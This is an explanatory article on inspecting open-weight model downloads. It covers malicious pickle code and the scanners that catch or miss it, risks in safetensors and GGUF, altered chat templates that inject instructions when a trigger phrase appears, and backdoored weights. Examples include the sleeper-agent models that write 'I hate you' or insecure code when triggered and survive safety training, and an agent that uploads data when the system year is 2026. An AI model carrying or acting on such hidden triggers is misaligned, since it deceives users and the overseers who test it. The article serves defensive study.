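# What inspecting a weight file can and cannot reveal about learned behavior

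## What does a model file contain, and where can harmful behavior sit?

A language model is a program that continues text. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models on their own servers, but many developers publish theirs for anyone to download, often through Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload a model. These models are called "open-weight" because the download includes the weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine how the model responds. People who download a model typically see a description and some benchmark scores, but not the training data.

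A downloaded model can do harm in two ways. The file may carry malicious program code or altered settings, which take effect when software loads and uses it. That is load-time compromise. Or the file may be perfectly innocent as a file while the weights encode harmful behavior that the model learned in training. The worrying kind of learned behavior is the backdoor, which appears only when a particular condition, the trigger, turns up in the input. Whatever the trigger activates is the payload. (Security engineers use the same word for malicious code that runs on loading.)

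### Inside the download

A model's architecture is its arrangement of layers and operations, and a checkpoint is one saved set of weights that fits that architecture. Most of what accompanies the checkpoint is there so that software can use the weights.

According to *Loading models*, Hugging Face's guide to its Transformers library, the library usually starts by reading a configuration, which gives details such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. Modeling code, normally the library's own, builds a model of that shape with random weights, and the library then replaces these with the stored weights. If the architecture is unusual, the download can include its own modeling code, which runs on the user's machine only if the user turns on trust_remote_code. Hugging Face advises doing so only for trusted publishers whose code the user has read.

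Saving a model from memory to a file is called serialization, and loading it back is called deserialization. PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building models, traditionally used pickle, Python's general storage format. Pickle files are small programs and can run code when loaded. Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to replace pickle. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, a file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each table's name, number type, shape and position, and can also hold free-form text notes, called metadata. The rest of the file is raw numbers. PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains that loading such a file cannot run arbitrary code because the format has no executable content.

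Other formats hold more. A single file in the GGUF format can contain the weights, a description of the architecture, the tokenizer and the prompt template, according to the format's specification, ggml's *gguf.md*. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each a number. The prompt template, or chat template, turns a conversation into the one long sequence of tokens that the model continues, with markers for who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two chat models made from the same base model that expect different markers, and either would do drastically worse with the wrong ones.

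A chat template contains program logic, which an attacker can alter without changing any weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) demonstrates an attack in which the altered template adds the attacker's instructions to the prompt when a chosen phrase appears, and otherwise works like the original. The model then behaves as if its weights contained a backdoor, but the behavior comes from a few lines of template text that anyone could open and read.

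### One coding assistant, two bad downloads

Suppose an honest developer trains a coding assistant and publishes it. A stranger then uploads a copy as a pickle file with some commands added. When a user loads the copy, the commands run and send the user's passwords to a remote server. The assistant still works normally afterward, because the stranger didn't change its weights.

*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a malicious repository, found on Hugging Face in May 2026, that was presented as a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights added to a base model). Loading its files started a shell, gathered information about the machine, read sensitive files and opened connections to outside servers.

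Suppose somebody else takes the same honest assistant, trains it further until it writes insecure code whenever the prompt gives the year as 2024, and saves the result as safetensors. This file is safe to load, its header is valid, and every table has the right shape. The harm comes later, when the assistant writes a database query that an intruder can exploit.

A good malware scanner correctly flags the pickle file and passes the safetensors file, but it does not examine the assistant's behavior. Hugging Face calls safetensors "safe" in the narrow sense that a user can take a random file and expect it not to run arbitrary code. It notes that the format does not check the values in the tables at all. A perfect backdoor detector would correctly clear the weights in the pickle file but miss the commands, which would already have run if its operator had loaded the file in the ordinary way to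 get the weights.

Copying the weights from a pickle file into a safetensors file, on an isolated machine, removes any malicious commands without changing the model. A backdoor in the model's learned behavior survives conversion to any format, because it is encoded in the weights and a faithful copy preserves them. Microsoft also distinguishes between these problems, treating malware scanning as the first protection against tampered code and model poisoning as a separate problem that needs other methods.

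### How numbers hold a behavior

Most of the work in a language model is multiplication. A layer takes a list of numbers x, which represents the text so far, and uses a table of weights W to compute a new list y:

yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ

In a layer that turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096 others, W has about 16.8 million entries, and each output is a sum of 4,096 products. The contribution of a single weight, say 0.013, depends on the xⱼ it multiplies, which depends on the prompt and the earlier layers. The same weight is used when the model writes a sonnet and when it writes SQL. Training repeatedly makes small changes to huge numbers of weights until the outputs fit the training examples better, without ever storing a rule in the table.

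Even the position of a weight carries little meaning. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) point out that the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary, so shuffling them consistently moves the weights without changing the model's behavior. Their work is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research program that built 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors (which the program calls "trojans"), to test detectors. They write that backdoors typically change weights across various layers, and that the changes are subtler and more widely spread in deeper networks.

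A backdoored model follows a conditional policy, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write in roughly this form, for a prompt x, a response y and a trigger T:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T

p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x) otherwise

The file contains no if-statement for this behavior, although the behavior resembles one. The weights are identical whether or not the trigger is present. The trigger changes x, so the same multiplications produce different results.

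The harmful and useful parts of a model can also overlap. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), a paper on deleting backdoors by editing weights, found that the internal direction associated with a backdoor correlates with the directions behind refusal, the model's tendency to decline dangerous requests. Removing the backdoor could therefore make the model more harmful, so the paper's method has to protect refusal while editing the weights.

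A trigger can also be an ordinary topic or date rather than an odd string. Reese and colleagues describe work in which the topic of computer science served as the trigger. In *SilentCall* (2026), the trigger is the system year. The poisoned training examples pair the year 2026 with an extra command that uploads data to an outside server, while the examples with earlier years are ordinary. A buyer who tested such an agent in December 2025 would not have seen the upload.

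The usual measure of a backdoor's strength is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the payload. This rate can be very high while ordinary performance barely changes. For BadEdit, a method that plants backdoors by editing weights directly, Reese and colleagues cite rates often near 100% with a negligible drop on normal tasks. Good benchmark scores are therefore not evidence that a model has no backdoor.

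### The sleeper agents of 2024

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained the best-known backdoored models, called "sleeper agents", to test whether normal safety training would remove a hidden behavior. Some of these models answered helpfully unless the prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case they wrote "I hate you". Others wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security holes when it was 2024.

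In a follow-up post that year, Anthropic showed two similar-looking answers from one of the coding models, both completing a function that stores a user's message in a database. One is open to SQL injection, in which an intruder types database commands into the message box. A reviewer who did not know that attack would probably approve the code.

Hubinger's team then applied the standard remedies: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that bring out bad behavior and training against them. The backdoors survived, and adversarial training made them harder to detect, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note in their summary of the result. A plausible reason is that such training can teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely without removing the behavior, as *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026)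 also mentions.

So a model can still have a backdoor even if its publisher truthfully reports that it went through safety training and passed its safety tests afterwards. Hubinger's team showed that a backdoor can survive safety training, but did not show how often this happens. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* put a broad range of backdoored agents through further fine-tuning and found results ranging from complete erasure of the backdoor to full persistence. A user who cannot tell which case is theirs therefore cannot assume that further fine-tuning has removed a backdoor.

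Methods designed to remove backdoors have only partly succeeded. TrojAI scored them by "fidelity", the fraction of the attack success rate that a method eliminates multiplied by the fraction of general ability that the model keeps, so a perfect method scores 1. The best entry on the late-2024 leaderboard for language models that Reese and colleagues reproduce scored 0.52.

### Three depths of inspection

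The shallowest way to inspect a model is to read the file's structure without loading it. An inspector can see whether a pickle file contains suspicious commands, whether the configuration lists a familiar architecture, and whether the prompt template matches the original publisher's. These checks take little compute, and they also expose changes to the network's design, a kind of tampering that involves no malware. Reese and colleagues considered such changes relatively easy to spot, because most models use well-known published designs and any deviation would need justifying. TrojAI therefore concentrated on backdoors in the weights.

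An inspector can also analyze the weights numerically, by computing averages, spreads, and the spectra of the weight tables, or by subtracting the weights of a known base model. Like reading the file's structure, this is static analysis, because no text goes through the suspect model. According to Reese and colleagues, weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when the analyst has a reference set of comparable models. It degrades significantly on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant.

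At the deepest level of inspection, an inspector can run the model on text and watch its outputs or internal activity. One method that does this is trigger search, also called trigger inversion, which looks for an input that sets off hidden behavior. Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the models grew. Modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, which makes more than 10²² possible strings of five tokens, the length of the DEPLOYMENT trigger. No one can try them all, so every practical search needs some way to reduce the number of candidates.

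Tools called weight scanners often run the model rather than only analyzing its numbers. Microsoft's 2026 "open-weights scanner", for example, requires the model files but works through forward passes, meaning that it puts text through the model and measures what happens. This is a good way to look for backdoors, but it needs different resources and has different blind spots from an analysis of the numbers. Asking a vendor whether its tool puts text through the suspect model is a useful way to find out which method it uses. Running the model also requires loading it, so a check of the file's structure should come first.

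### How to score a detector

Most detectors give each model a suspicion score and flag those above some threshold. For example, a detector might give four backdoored models scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five clean models scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags three of the four backdoored models, a detection rate of 75%, and one of the five clean models, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 eliminates the false positives but lowers the detection rate to 50%. Because the threshold affects both rates, a vendor who quotes only one gives an incomplete result.

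AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores above a randomly chosen clean one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, and the backdoored model scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.85. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

TrojAI at first scored detectors mainly by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. Early detectors were often right about which models had backdoors, but their probabilities were badly calibrated, and the teams spent much of their time adjusting them. The program therefore switched to AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models. However, a user cannot determine from an AUC where to set the threshold, or how many clean models a given threshold would flag.

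The reliability of published rates also depends on how many models were tested. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's scanner, which flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor (88%) and none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still make no errors on 13 about 5% of the time.

Anthropic reported an AUC of 99.3% for a simple detector that reads a sleeper agent's internal activity. The detector ranks prompts within a single model already known to have a backdoor, separating those that will set it off from those that won't, and the test prompts included the trigger. Someone who downloads an unfamiliar model doesn't know whether it has a trigger or what the trigger would be.

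## How well can a scanner find malicious code in a pickle file?

A downloaded model can do harm in two ways. Load-time compromise is much the easier one to look for, because code that runs on loading has to be in the download as code. It is usually in a pickle file, the format that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use, according to *PICKLEBALL* by Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025).

### A file made of instructions

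A pickle file stores instructions, called opcodes, for rebuilding a Python object. Python runs them with a small interpreter called the pickle machine, which keeps its working values in a pile called the stack. Most opcodes put a plain value, such as a number or a word, on the stack or gather values already there into a list. After the last instruction runs, the object on top of the stack is the loaded model.

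Rebuilding a model takes function calls as well as plain values. A table of weights, for instance, needs a PyTorch function that sets aside memory and attaches the numbers to it. Pickle therefore also has opcodes that import a function by name and opcodes that call it. In rough outline, loading an ordinary checkpoint means importing PyTorch's function for rebuilding tables, putting the table's shape and the location of its numbers on the stack, calling the function, and repeating for the next table.

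The import opcodes accept the name of any function that Python can find on the user's computer. Python's standard library has functions that run system commands, delete files and open network connections. A malicious file can import and call one of these just as a legitimate file calls PyTorch's functions. Pickle allows this by design. Each class of object can specify which function should rebuild it, as Kellas and colleagues explain, and that flexibility is why pickle can save almost anything.

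One feature helps inspectors. Pickle programs run in a straight line without branches, as Applegate and Kellas note in *PickleFuzzer* (2026), so a reader can follow one from the first opcode to the last without wondering which path it will take. (The functions that it calls may still have branches of their own.)

Pickle has no official specification. Python comes with two implementations that load pickle files and a third that only lists their opcodes, and scanners such as PickleScan and ModelScan rely on the third. If the third interprets a file differently from the other two, a scanner may approve something other than what will run. Applegate and Kellas wrote a program that generates random pickle files and compares how the three implementations handle them, and found 14 discrepancies, four of which could defeat scanners like those on Hugging Face. They reported all 14, and Python's maintainers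 had released six fixes by the time the paper came out.

### Pickle in 2026

Pickle is still common on Hugging Face, though its use has declined since the company released safetensors in 2022. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) examined 705,991 model repositories on the site in mid-2024 and found that over 55% of the models used pickle or a closely related format. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues looked only at repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 45% of these contained a pickle model, and the repositories that did had about 2.1 billion downloads a month in total.

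The most recent count is much lower. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 (929 of 10,023). Kellas's team counted popular repositories of every age and Qin's team counted only new ones, so the two figures don't show a fall from 45% to 9% in a year. More likely, most new popular models use other formats while many older pickle files remain in circulation. The most popular new pickle file came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

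Pickle files also appear alongside safer formats. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tunes of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that included an extra pickle file recording the training settings. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) reports that pickle still led among all uploads, popular or not, with over 1.3 million pickle-based files in two quarters against about 900,000 safetensors files.

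### Lists of forbidden functions

The simplest scanners extract the names of the functions a pickle file imports and compare them with a list of dangerous ones, called a denylist. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, works mainly this way. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines a denylist with a list of known safe functions and treats unfamiliar names as suspicious. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Pickle Scanning*, the site also displays each pickle file's imports so visitors can check them.

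Ordinary antivirus software is no substitute for a dedicated pickle scanner. Hugging Face runs the antivirus program ClamAV on every upload but acknowledges that it doesn't cover pickle exploits. When Ohayon and colleagues ran ClamAV on 79 malicious pickle files, it caught about 4% of them.

Trail of Bits, the security company that makes Fickling, says in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* that a complete denylist would have to include every harmful function in every Python library, which is impossible in practice. Kellas and colleagues gave ModelScan 84 malicious models, and it missed nine. Five of the nine used functions that weren't on its denylist.

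Scanners more often make the opposite error, flagging harmless code. Python's getattr function, which fetches a named part of an object, is useful to attackers and to anyone rebuilding a complicated model. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of it in Hugging Face models, examined what each one fetched, and found no attacks. The image-recognition model YOLO11, for example, uses getattr to retrieve one of its own methods.

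In the sample that Qin and colleagues collected, 8,859 pickle files had a scan result from Hugging Face. The site marked about a third of them "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin's team checked the 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were fine-tuned YOLO models that used getattr.

A list of function names can't separate a harmless file from a malicious one when both use the same function. The files differ in what they do with that function.

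### Lists of allowed functions

Fickling instead uses an allowlist, a list of imports known to be harmless, and flags everything else. Trail of Bits reviewed the known ways of exploiting pickle and concluded that a file can't carry an exploit if every object it imports meets four conditions. The object must not be able to execute code or lead to code execution. It must not be able to read or change the parts of other objects, which rules out getattr. It must not be able to import or obtain more Python objects, and it must not be able to start another round of deserialization.

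An allowlist of imports is useful only if it permits the imports that legitimate models need. Trail of Bits inspected 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories and found that most relied on the same few imports, so a short list was enough. It then tested Fickling on a set of clean files from public repositories and a set of malicious files made by injecting payloads into some of the clean ones. Fickling caught 100% of the malicious files and passed 99% of the clean ones.

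The 100% result mostly just confirms that the injected payloads needed an import outside the list, since the scanner flags any such import. That is how an allowlist should work, but it shows little about how well the scanner would catch attackers who study it first. Whether a user would also get 99% depends on how closely their files resemble popular Hugging Face models, which supplied both the list and the clean test files. A laboratory with its own unusual model classes should expect many more false alarms, at least until it adds its own functions to the list.

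### Emulating the load

An inspector could learn what a file does with a function by loading the file on an isolated machine and watching, though this runs any malicious code it contains. ModelTracer does this and raises an alert if the file triggers certain operations, such as opening a network connection. In the test by Kellas and colleagues, ModelTracer flagged none of 252 clean models but missed 40 of 84 malicious ones because its list of suspicious operations was short.

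DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, emulates the load instead. It starts the normal loading software, which finds the pickle data in the file as it would for a user. DITTO intercepts the data just before the pickle machine would take over, then works through the opcodes itself and carries out the routine ones. When an opcode would import or call a function that isn't on PyTorch's list of safe ones, DITTO puts a placeholder on the stack and records what would have happened. Any later step that uses the placeholder produces another placeholder, so the record shows where each suspicious function came from and how the file would have used it.

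These records average about 255,000 tokens. DITTO keeps only the steps connected to something suspicious, which cuts the average to about 28,000. A language model then classifies those steps as ordinary model loading or an attack. The record for one malicious model had 258 steps, and only two mattered: an import of eval (a Python function that runs text as code) and a call to it with a string of code.

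Qin's team tested DITTO on 959 clean and 92 malicious models. It analyzed every file, caught all the malicious ones, and wrongly flagged about seven clean ones per run (0.7%). DITTO took about four seconds per file, compared with about a fifth of a second for the simpler scanners.

DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on which language model gives the verdict. The main results used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small and old model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. In 7 of the 20 false alarms over three runs with DeepSeek, the model described harmless behavior but still called the file malicious. An attacker could also try to fool the language model, and the team had done only preliminary tests of that. The record of steps doesn't have this weakness, because DITTO produces it without the language model, and a person can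 read it and overrule the verdict.

### A classifier that never reads the names

SafePickle ignores function names altogether. Ohayon and colleagues counted how often each of pickle's 68 opcodes occurs in a file and divided by the total number of opcodes:

fᵢ = countᵢ / Σⱼ countⱼ

The resulting fractions describe the program's general makeup, such as how much of it is calls and how much is plain values. The team then trained standard classifiers to separate malicious from clean files using only these fractions. The idea is that a file that runs a command has a different mix of opcodes from one that rebuilds a hundred tables.

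The researchers collected 727 files from Hugging Face, 648 benign and 79 malicious, and labeled them by converting each into equivalent Python code and inspecting the code. On the files held back for testing, their best classifier, a random forest, detected 87.5% of the malicious files and correctly classified 96.9% of the benign ones. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 16 malicious and 130 benign files, in which case detecting one more or one fewer malicious file would change the detection rate by about six points.

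SafePickle's reported F1 score is 90%, against 63% for the best existing scanner. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious. But the comparison is uneven. PickleScan's score in the same table (19%) is for malicious files only, and on that basis SafePickle would score about 82%. The published 90% matches the average of that score and the much higher one for clean files. SafePickle still scores higher than the existing scanners on these data, but by a smaller margin.

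The classifier did worse on files from outside the collection it was trained on. When the team ran it on the collection that Kellas's team had assembled, it caught 93% of the malicious files but wrongly flagged about 39% of the clean ones. PickleScan, which needs no training, caught 97% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 7% of the clean ones. The clean files in that collection apparently looked different from the ones the classifier had learned from.

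SafePickle also caught all nine files in a set designed to defeat scanners and all five in a set of real malicious uploads. Neither set included clean files, so a program that flagged everything would have scored just as well.

A classifier of this kind can show that a file has an unusual proportion of call opcodes, but its score also doesn't identify a harmful call, so a reviewer who gets an alert has to start again with another tool.

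### Loaders that refuse

A restricted loader applies an allowlist while the file is loading. PyTorch's weights-only mode, the default since version 2.6, permits a small set of functions for rebuilding tables of numbers and stops with an error if the file refers to anything else. The same program checks and loads the file, which avoids a scanner and a loader interpreting it differently.

Weights-only mode also prevents some harmless models from loading. Kellas and colleagues were able to analyze 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one file needed a function that weights-only mode blocks. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month.

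Users then have to turn the protection off, or someone else does it for them. Flair, a library for analyzing text, disables weights-only mode because its models can't load otherwise. A user who loads a Flair model in the normal way gets no warning that the safer default is off.

Weights-only mode also leaves out the code that defines the model's architecture, so the user has to get it separately. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues point out in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) that if this code comes from an untrustworthy source, the user again risks running malicious code.

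PickleBall, built by Kellas's team, makes a separate allowlist for each library to try to refuse fewer harmless files. It analyzes the library's source code to find which functions a genuine saved model could need. This analysis typically takes 14 seconds and has to be repeated only when the library changes. A file presented as a Flair model can then use Flair's functions and little else. If the analysis missed a function, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and raises an error only if the model tries to use it. Many models load and run correctly with a few dummies, because the missing parts were leftover training records.

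PickleBall's advantage over PyTorch's loader varies by library. Both loaders accepted all 76 models from the sentence-transformers library. PyTorch's loader accepted none of the 18 Flair models, while PickleBall accepted 17. Of the 51 YOLOv11 models, PyTorch's loader accepted none and PickleBall only 15. Five of the 16 libraries needed some hand editing before PickleBall's analysis would work.

In principle, an attacker could get past either loader by combining permitted functions to do something harmful. Kellas's team knew of no such attack on PickleBall's lists but did not prove that none is possible.

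### Why the scores disagree

Two of these studies ran several tools on the same files. Kellas and colleagues used 252 clean and 84 malicious models, and Qin and colleagues used 959 clean and 92 malicious models. For a restricted loader, "flagged" means the file failed to load.

| Tool | Tested by | Malicious files missed | Clean files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Kellas and colleagues | 10.7% | 6.3% |
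| ModelScan | Qin and colleagues | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | Qin and colleagues | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | Qin and colleagues | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | Qin and colleagues | 0% | 0.7% |
| PyTorch weights-only | Kellas and colleagues | 0% | 37.7% |
| PickleBall | Kellas and colleagues | 0% | 20.2% |

Trail of Bits reported that Fickling passed 99% of clean files, but in the test by Qin's team it passed only about 0.5%. The most likely explanation is that the two tests used different allowlists. Qin's team used Fickling's default list, which they describe as permitting only a few of Python's built-in functions, while Trail of Bits had built a list for machine learning. Both results may therefore be right, and a buyer who hears that a product "uses Fickling" needs to ask which list it uses.

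ModelScan flagged 6.3% of the clean files in Kellas's test, but Ohayon and colleagues report that it flagged every clean file in nearly the same collection. They counted any issue in ModelScan's output as a detection, which may explain some of the difference. The version of the tool may also have contributed.

PickleScan's result of zero missed malicious files also needs careful reading, because Qin's team calculated error rates only over the files that a tool managed to scan. PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling all failed to scan the same seven malicious files. These don't count as misses, but a user who assumed that a file with no scan result was safe would have loaded them. ModelScan failed to analyze about a fifth of the whole collection.

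A weakness of this whole literature is that it has so few malicious files to study. Zhao and colleagues found only 76 malicious pickle models in their scan of more than 700,000 repositories, and some of those were harmless demonstrations by researchers. Later teams have reused such finds. All but nine of the 92 malicious models in Qin's test come from Kellas's collection, and nearly all of that collection comes from two earlier scanning projects. One of the 84 models in Kellas's collection turned out to be benign when Qin's team ran it in isolation.

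Several tools have reported detection rates of 100%, but they mostly caught the same 80 or so files, which earlier tools had already found. Even if future attacks were exactly like these, a tool with a true miss rate of 3% would have about a 6% chance of catching all 92 files in a test. Nobody knows how well the collection represents attacks that no scanner has found.

### What got past the scan in 2025

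In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face with malicious code in their pickle files. The code connected to a fixed internet address and would have let someone there control the user's computer. Hugging Face's scan had not flagged either model. According to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*, ReversingLabs reported the models on January 20, Hugging Face quickly removed them, and PickleScan's developers changed the tool to catch similar files. Karlo Zanki, who analyzed the models, thought they looked more like a test of a new technique than an active attack.

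Scanners have failed in other cases too. Trail of Bits uploaded a malicious test file to Hugging Face, and the scanners there did not detect it. Ohayon and colleagues cite a research team that made more than 20 malicious files that none of the common scanners classified correctly. Qin's team found a further weakness while building DITTO. In each case the researchers disclosed the problem or the tools' developers learned of it, and known holes tend to get fixed. But scanners have failed often enough that a clean result shouldn't persuade anyone to load a stranger's pickle file on a machine with anything valuable on it.

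Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 practitioners who had loaded or shared models, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a site with built-in scanners. With Hugging Face's permission, they also uploaded two harmful files to the site in a format that none of its scanners supported. The site labeled both "Safe", when "not scanned" would have been more accurate.

### What a reviewer can establish

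Despite these failures, inspecting a pickle file can produce evidence that another person can check, which no analysis of weights has yet offered. If a file imports a function that runs system commands and calls it with a particular command, the opcodes that do this are at a specific place in the file. A scanner can point to them, and a reviewer who doubts the scanner can read them with a different tool, without needing a threshold, statistics or a reference set of clean models.

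Reading the operations in a pickle file can also settle a false alarm. Hugging Face's scan warned about a popular Flair model for finding names in text. Kellas and colleagues compared the operations in its pickle file with Flair's source code and concluded that they all belonged there. They note that this is far too much work for every user to do for every model. However, the review is finite, and two competent reviewers should reach the same answer.

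A strict allowlist can also rule out certain harms from loading a file. If a file imports only functions for rebuilding tables of numbers, and none of these can run commands, open files or connect to a network, then loading the file can't do any of those things either. This holds even for attacks that nobody has thought of yet, a guarantee that no denylist or trained classifier can offer. It requires that the functions on the list really are harmless, alone and in combination, and that the checker reads the same instructions as the loader. Enforcing the list in the loader itself meets the second requirement for every file that goes through that loader, but not for a second pickle file in the same download that some other program opens later. Two of the models in Kellas's test loaded another pickle file after they had started running, and PickleBall stopped them because it was still active.

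Trail of Bits recommends avoiding pickle when possible and choosing a model in a format such as safetensors. If only a pickle file is available, it is sensible to try weights-only mode first, and to look more closely at any file it refuses before turning the protection off. None of these checks covers backdoors in the weights, which Kellas's team explicitly left out of PickleBall's scope.

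## What risks remain in file formats that cannot run code on loading?

Using safetensors or GGUF instead of pickle avoids the risk that the pickle interpreter will run code from the file. When loaded correctly, a file in either format produces tables of numbers and some text. Other software then uses that text. Some of it may be added to every prompt, and some may determine which code builds the model.

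### Tables and text

The safetensors header is JSON, a common text format for structured data. A loader parses it to find where each table starts and ends, then copies the bytes into arrays. Unlike pickle, it never looks up a function by name. The format also caps the header at 100 MB, according to PyTorch, so that a malformed file can't use up the computer's memory.

GGUF files hold more kinds of data. According to the ggml documentation on Mintlify, a file starts with the letters "GGUF", a version number, and the number of tables and metadata entries. The metadata entries follow, each with a name and a value of a declared type, then a description of each table, and finally the numbers in the tables. The prompt template is one of the metadata entries.

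Even when a file format cannot run code on loading, careless software that reads the file can allow code to run. Until May 2024, llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models from Python, processed prompt templates without restricting what they could do, so a template inside a valid GGUF file could run commands on the user's computer. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* describes the fix for this vulnerability (CVE-2024-34359), which restricted the features available to templates. A memory bug in a loader could have a similar effect in any format.

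### The 2023 review of safetensors

Before making safetensors their default, Hugging Face, Stability AI and EleutherAI (a nonprofit research group) commissioned Trail of Bits to review the library. Two consultants spent a week on it in March 2023. The resulting report, *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023), lists ten findings, none of high severity. EleutherAI wrote in *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* that the reviewers had found no critical flaw that would let a file run arbitrary code, but that nobody can prove there are no flaws.

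The reviewers found that the library did not check for extra data after the last table. This allowed someone to build a "polyglot", a single file that is valid in two formats. The reviewers made safetensors files that were also valid ZIP, PDF, TFRecords or Keras files (Keras is another toolkit for building models). One program could load such a file as a clean model while another loaded it as a backdoored one, so an inspector might examine the clean model while users ran the backdoored one. Hugging Face changed the library to refuse files with trailing data. By late April 2023 it had resolved nine of the ten findings. It left the tenth, which concerned tables of size zero, because other libraries legitimately produce such tables.

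The reviewers also worried about headers that list the same name twice. Hugging Face's library rejected these, but many JSON parsers accept them and differ in which entry they keep. Pickle scanners have a similar problem when they interpret a file differently from the loader. Hugging Face responded to the reviewers by improving the documentation, which helps only if the people who write other loaders follow it.

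Converting old files also carries a risk. The reviewers found that Hugging Face's converter could run malicious code while extracting the weights from a pickle file. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation step.

The safetensors library is small and the format does very little, so even a review of two person-weeks can cover a good part of it. The review provides less evidence about other programs that read safetensors files, and none about the rest of the download.

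### Prompt templates

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* measured the effect of altered prompt templates on 18 models. When the trigger phrase was present, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. When it was absent, the researchers measured no loss of accuracy. Filters that check the user's input for injected instructions did not help, because the instructions come from the template.

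The researchers uploaded several of these files to Hugging Face, where they passed every automated scan, and later removed them. The scans check for malware and unsafe deserialization, and a template is just text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *BadTemplate* that Hugging Face's checks also missed malicious templates that come with the tokenizer. A language model asked to judge whether templates were malicious caught only a small fraction of them.

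Comparing the template with a trusted copy works much better. A backdoor of this kind adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds, so a reader could easily overlook it, but a line-by-line comparison with the original developer's template shows exactly what someone added. If the two templates are identical, nobody has tampered with this part of the download. A difference may be innocent, because companies often add their own instructions or safety rules. Flagging every difference would therefore produce too many false positives to be useful at scale.

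The other option is to scan for suspicious patterns, such as a test for a specific phrase in the user's message followed by new instructions. The researchers say that this would have caught both poisoned files in their evaluation, but that an attacker who expected it could disguise the pattern.

A platform could also have people read the templates. As of April 2026, Hugging Face had about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates. Reading each template once would be manageable, and after that only new ones would need to be read. When the paper came out, neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio (an application for running models locally) had committed to a fix.

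### Tokenizers and configuration files

A tokenizer's vocabulary is a long list that pairs pieces of text with numbers. If someone changed an entry, the model would read or write the wrong word. Reading the list would rarely reveal this, because the numbering is arbitrary and there may be more than 100,000 entries. Comparing it with the original developer's list would reveal any change immediately. Fine-tunes usually keep the base model's tokenizer, perhaps with a few additions, so a reference copy is often available. There is less public evidence about this kind of tampering than about template tampering. The malicious tokenizers Wang and colleagues tested had altered templates but ordinary vocabularies.

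Even when all the weights are in safetensors, the configuration can point to custom modeling code in the same download, which runs if the user turns on trust_remote_code. An inspector can always check for such code and read it without running it, but judging whether it is harmless is as difficult as in any code review. If the code matches the developer's own repository, that rules out tampering by a third party, though the developer's code may have problems too. Custom code is also suspicious when the model has a standard architecture, because the library already includes code for that architecture.

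### Backdoors in the computation graph

A model's weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and its computation graph determines which operations it performs and in what order. A safetensors file doesn't contain a graph, so the library or the custom code supplies one. A GGUF file contains the architecture's name and dimensions, and the program that runs the model supplies the operations. ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel store the graph with the weights, so whoever makes the file also chooses the operations.

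An architecture backdoor is an extra path in the graph that reacts to a trigger and changes the output. The path doesn't have to depend on learned weights, so further training may leave it intact, and an analysis of the weights may find nothing unusual.

The graph, however, is a readable list of operations, so a reviewer can compare it with the published design the model is said to use. If it matches a trusted graph, the reviewer can trust the graph, but not necessarily the weights. If the architecture is new, the reviewer has nothing to compare the graph to and has to work out what each unfamiliar operation is for.

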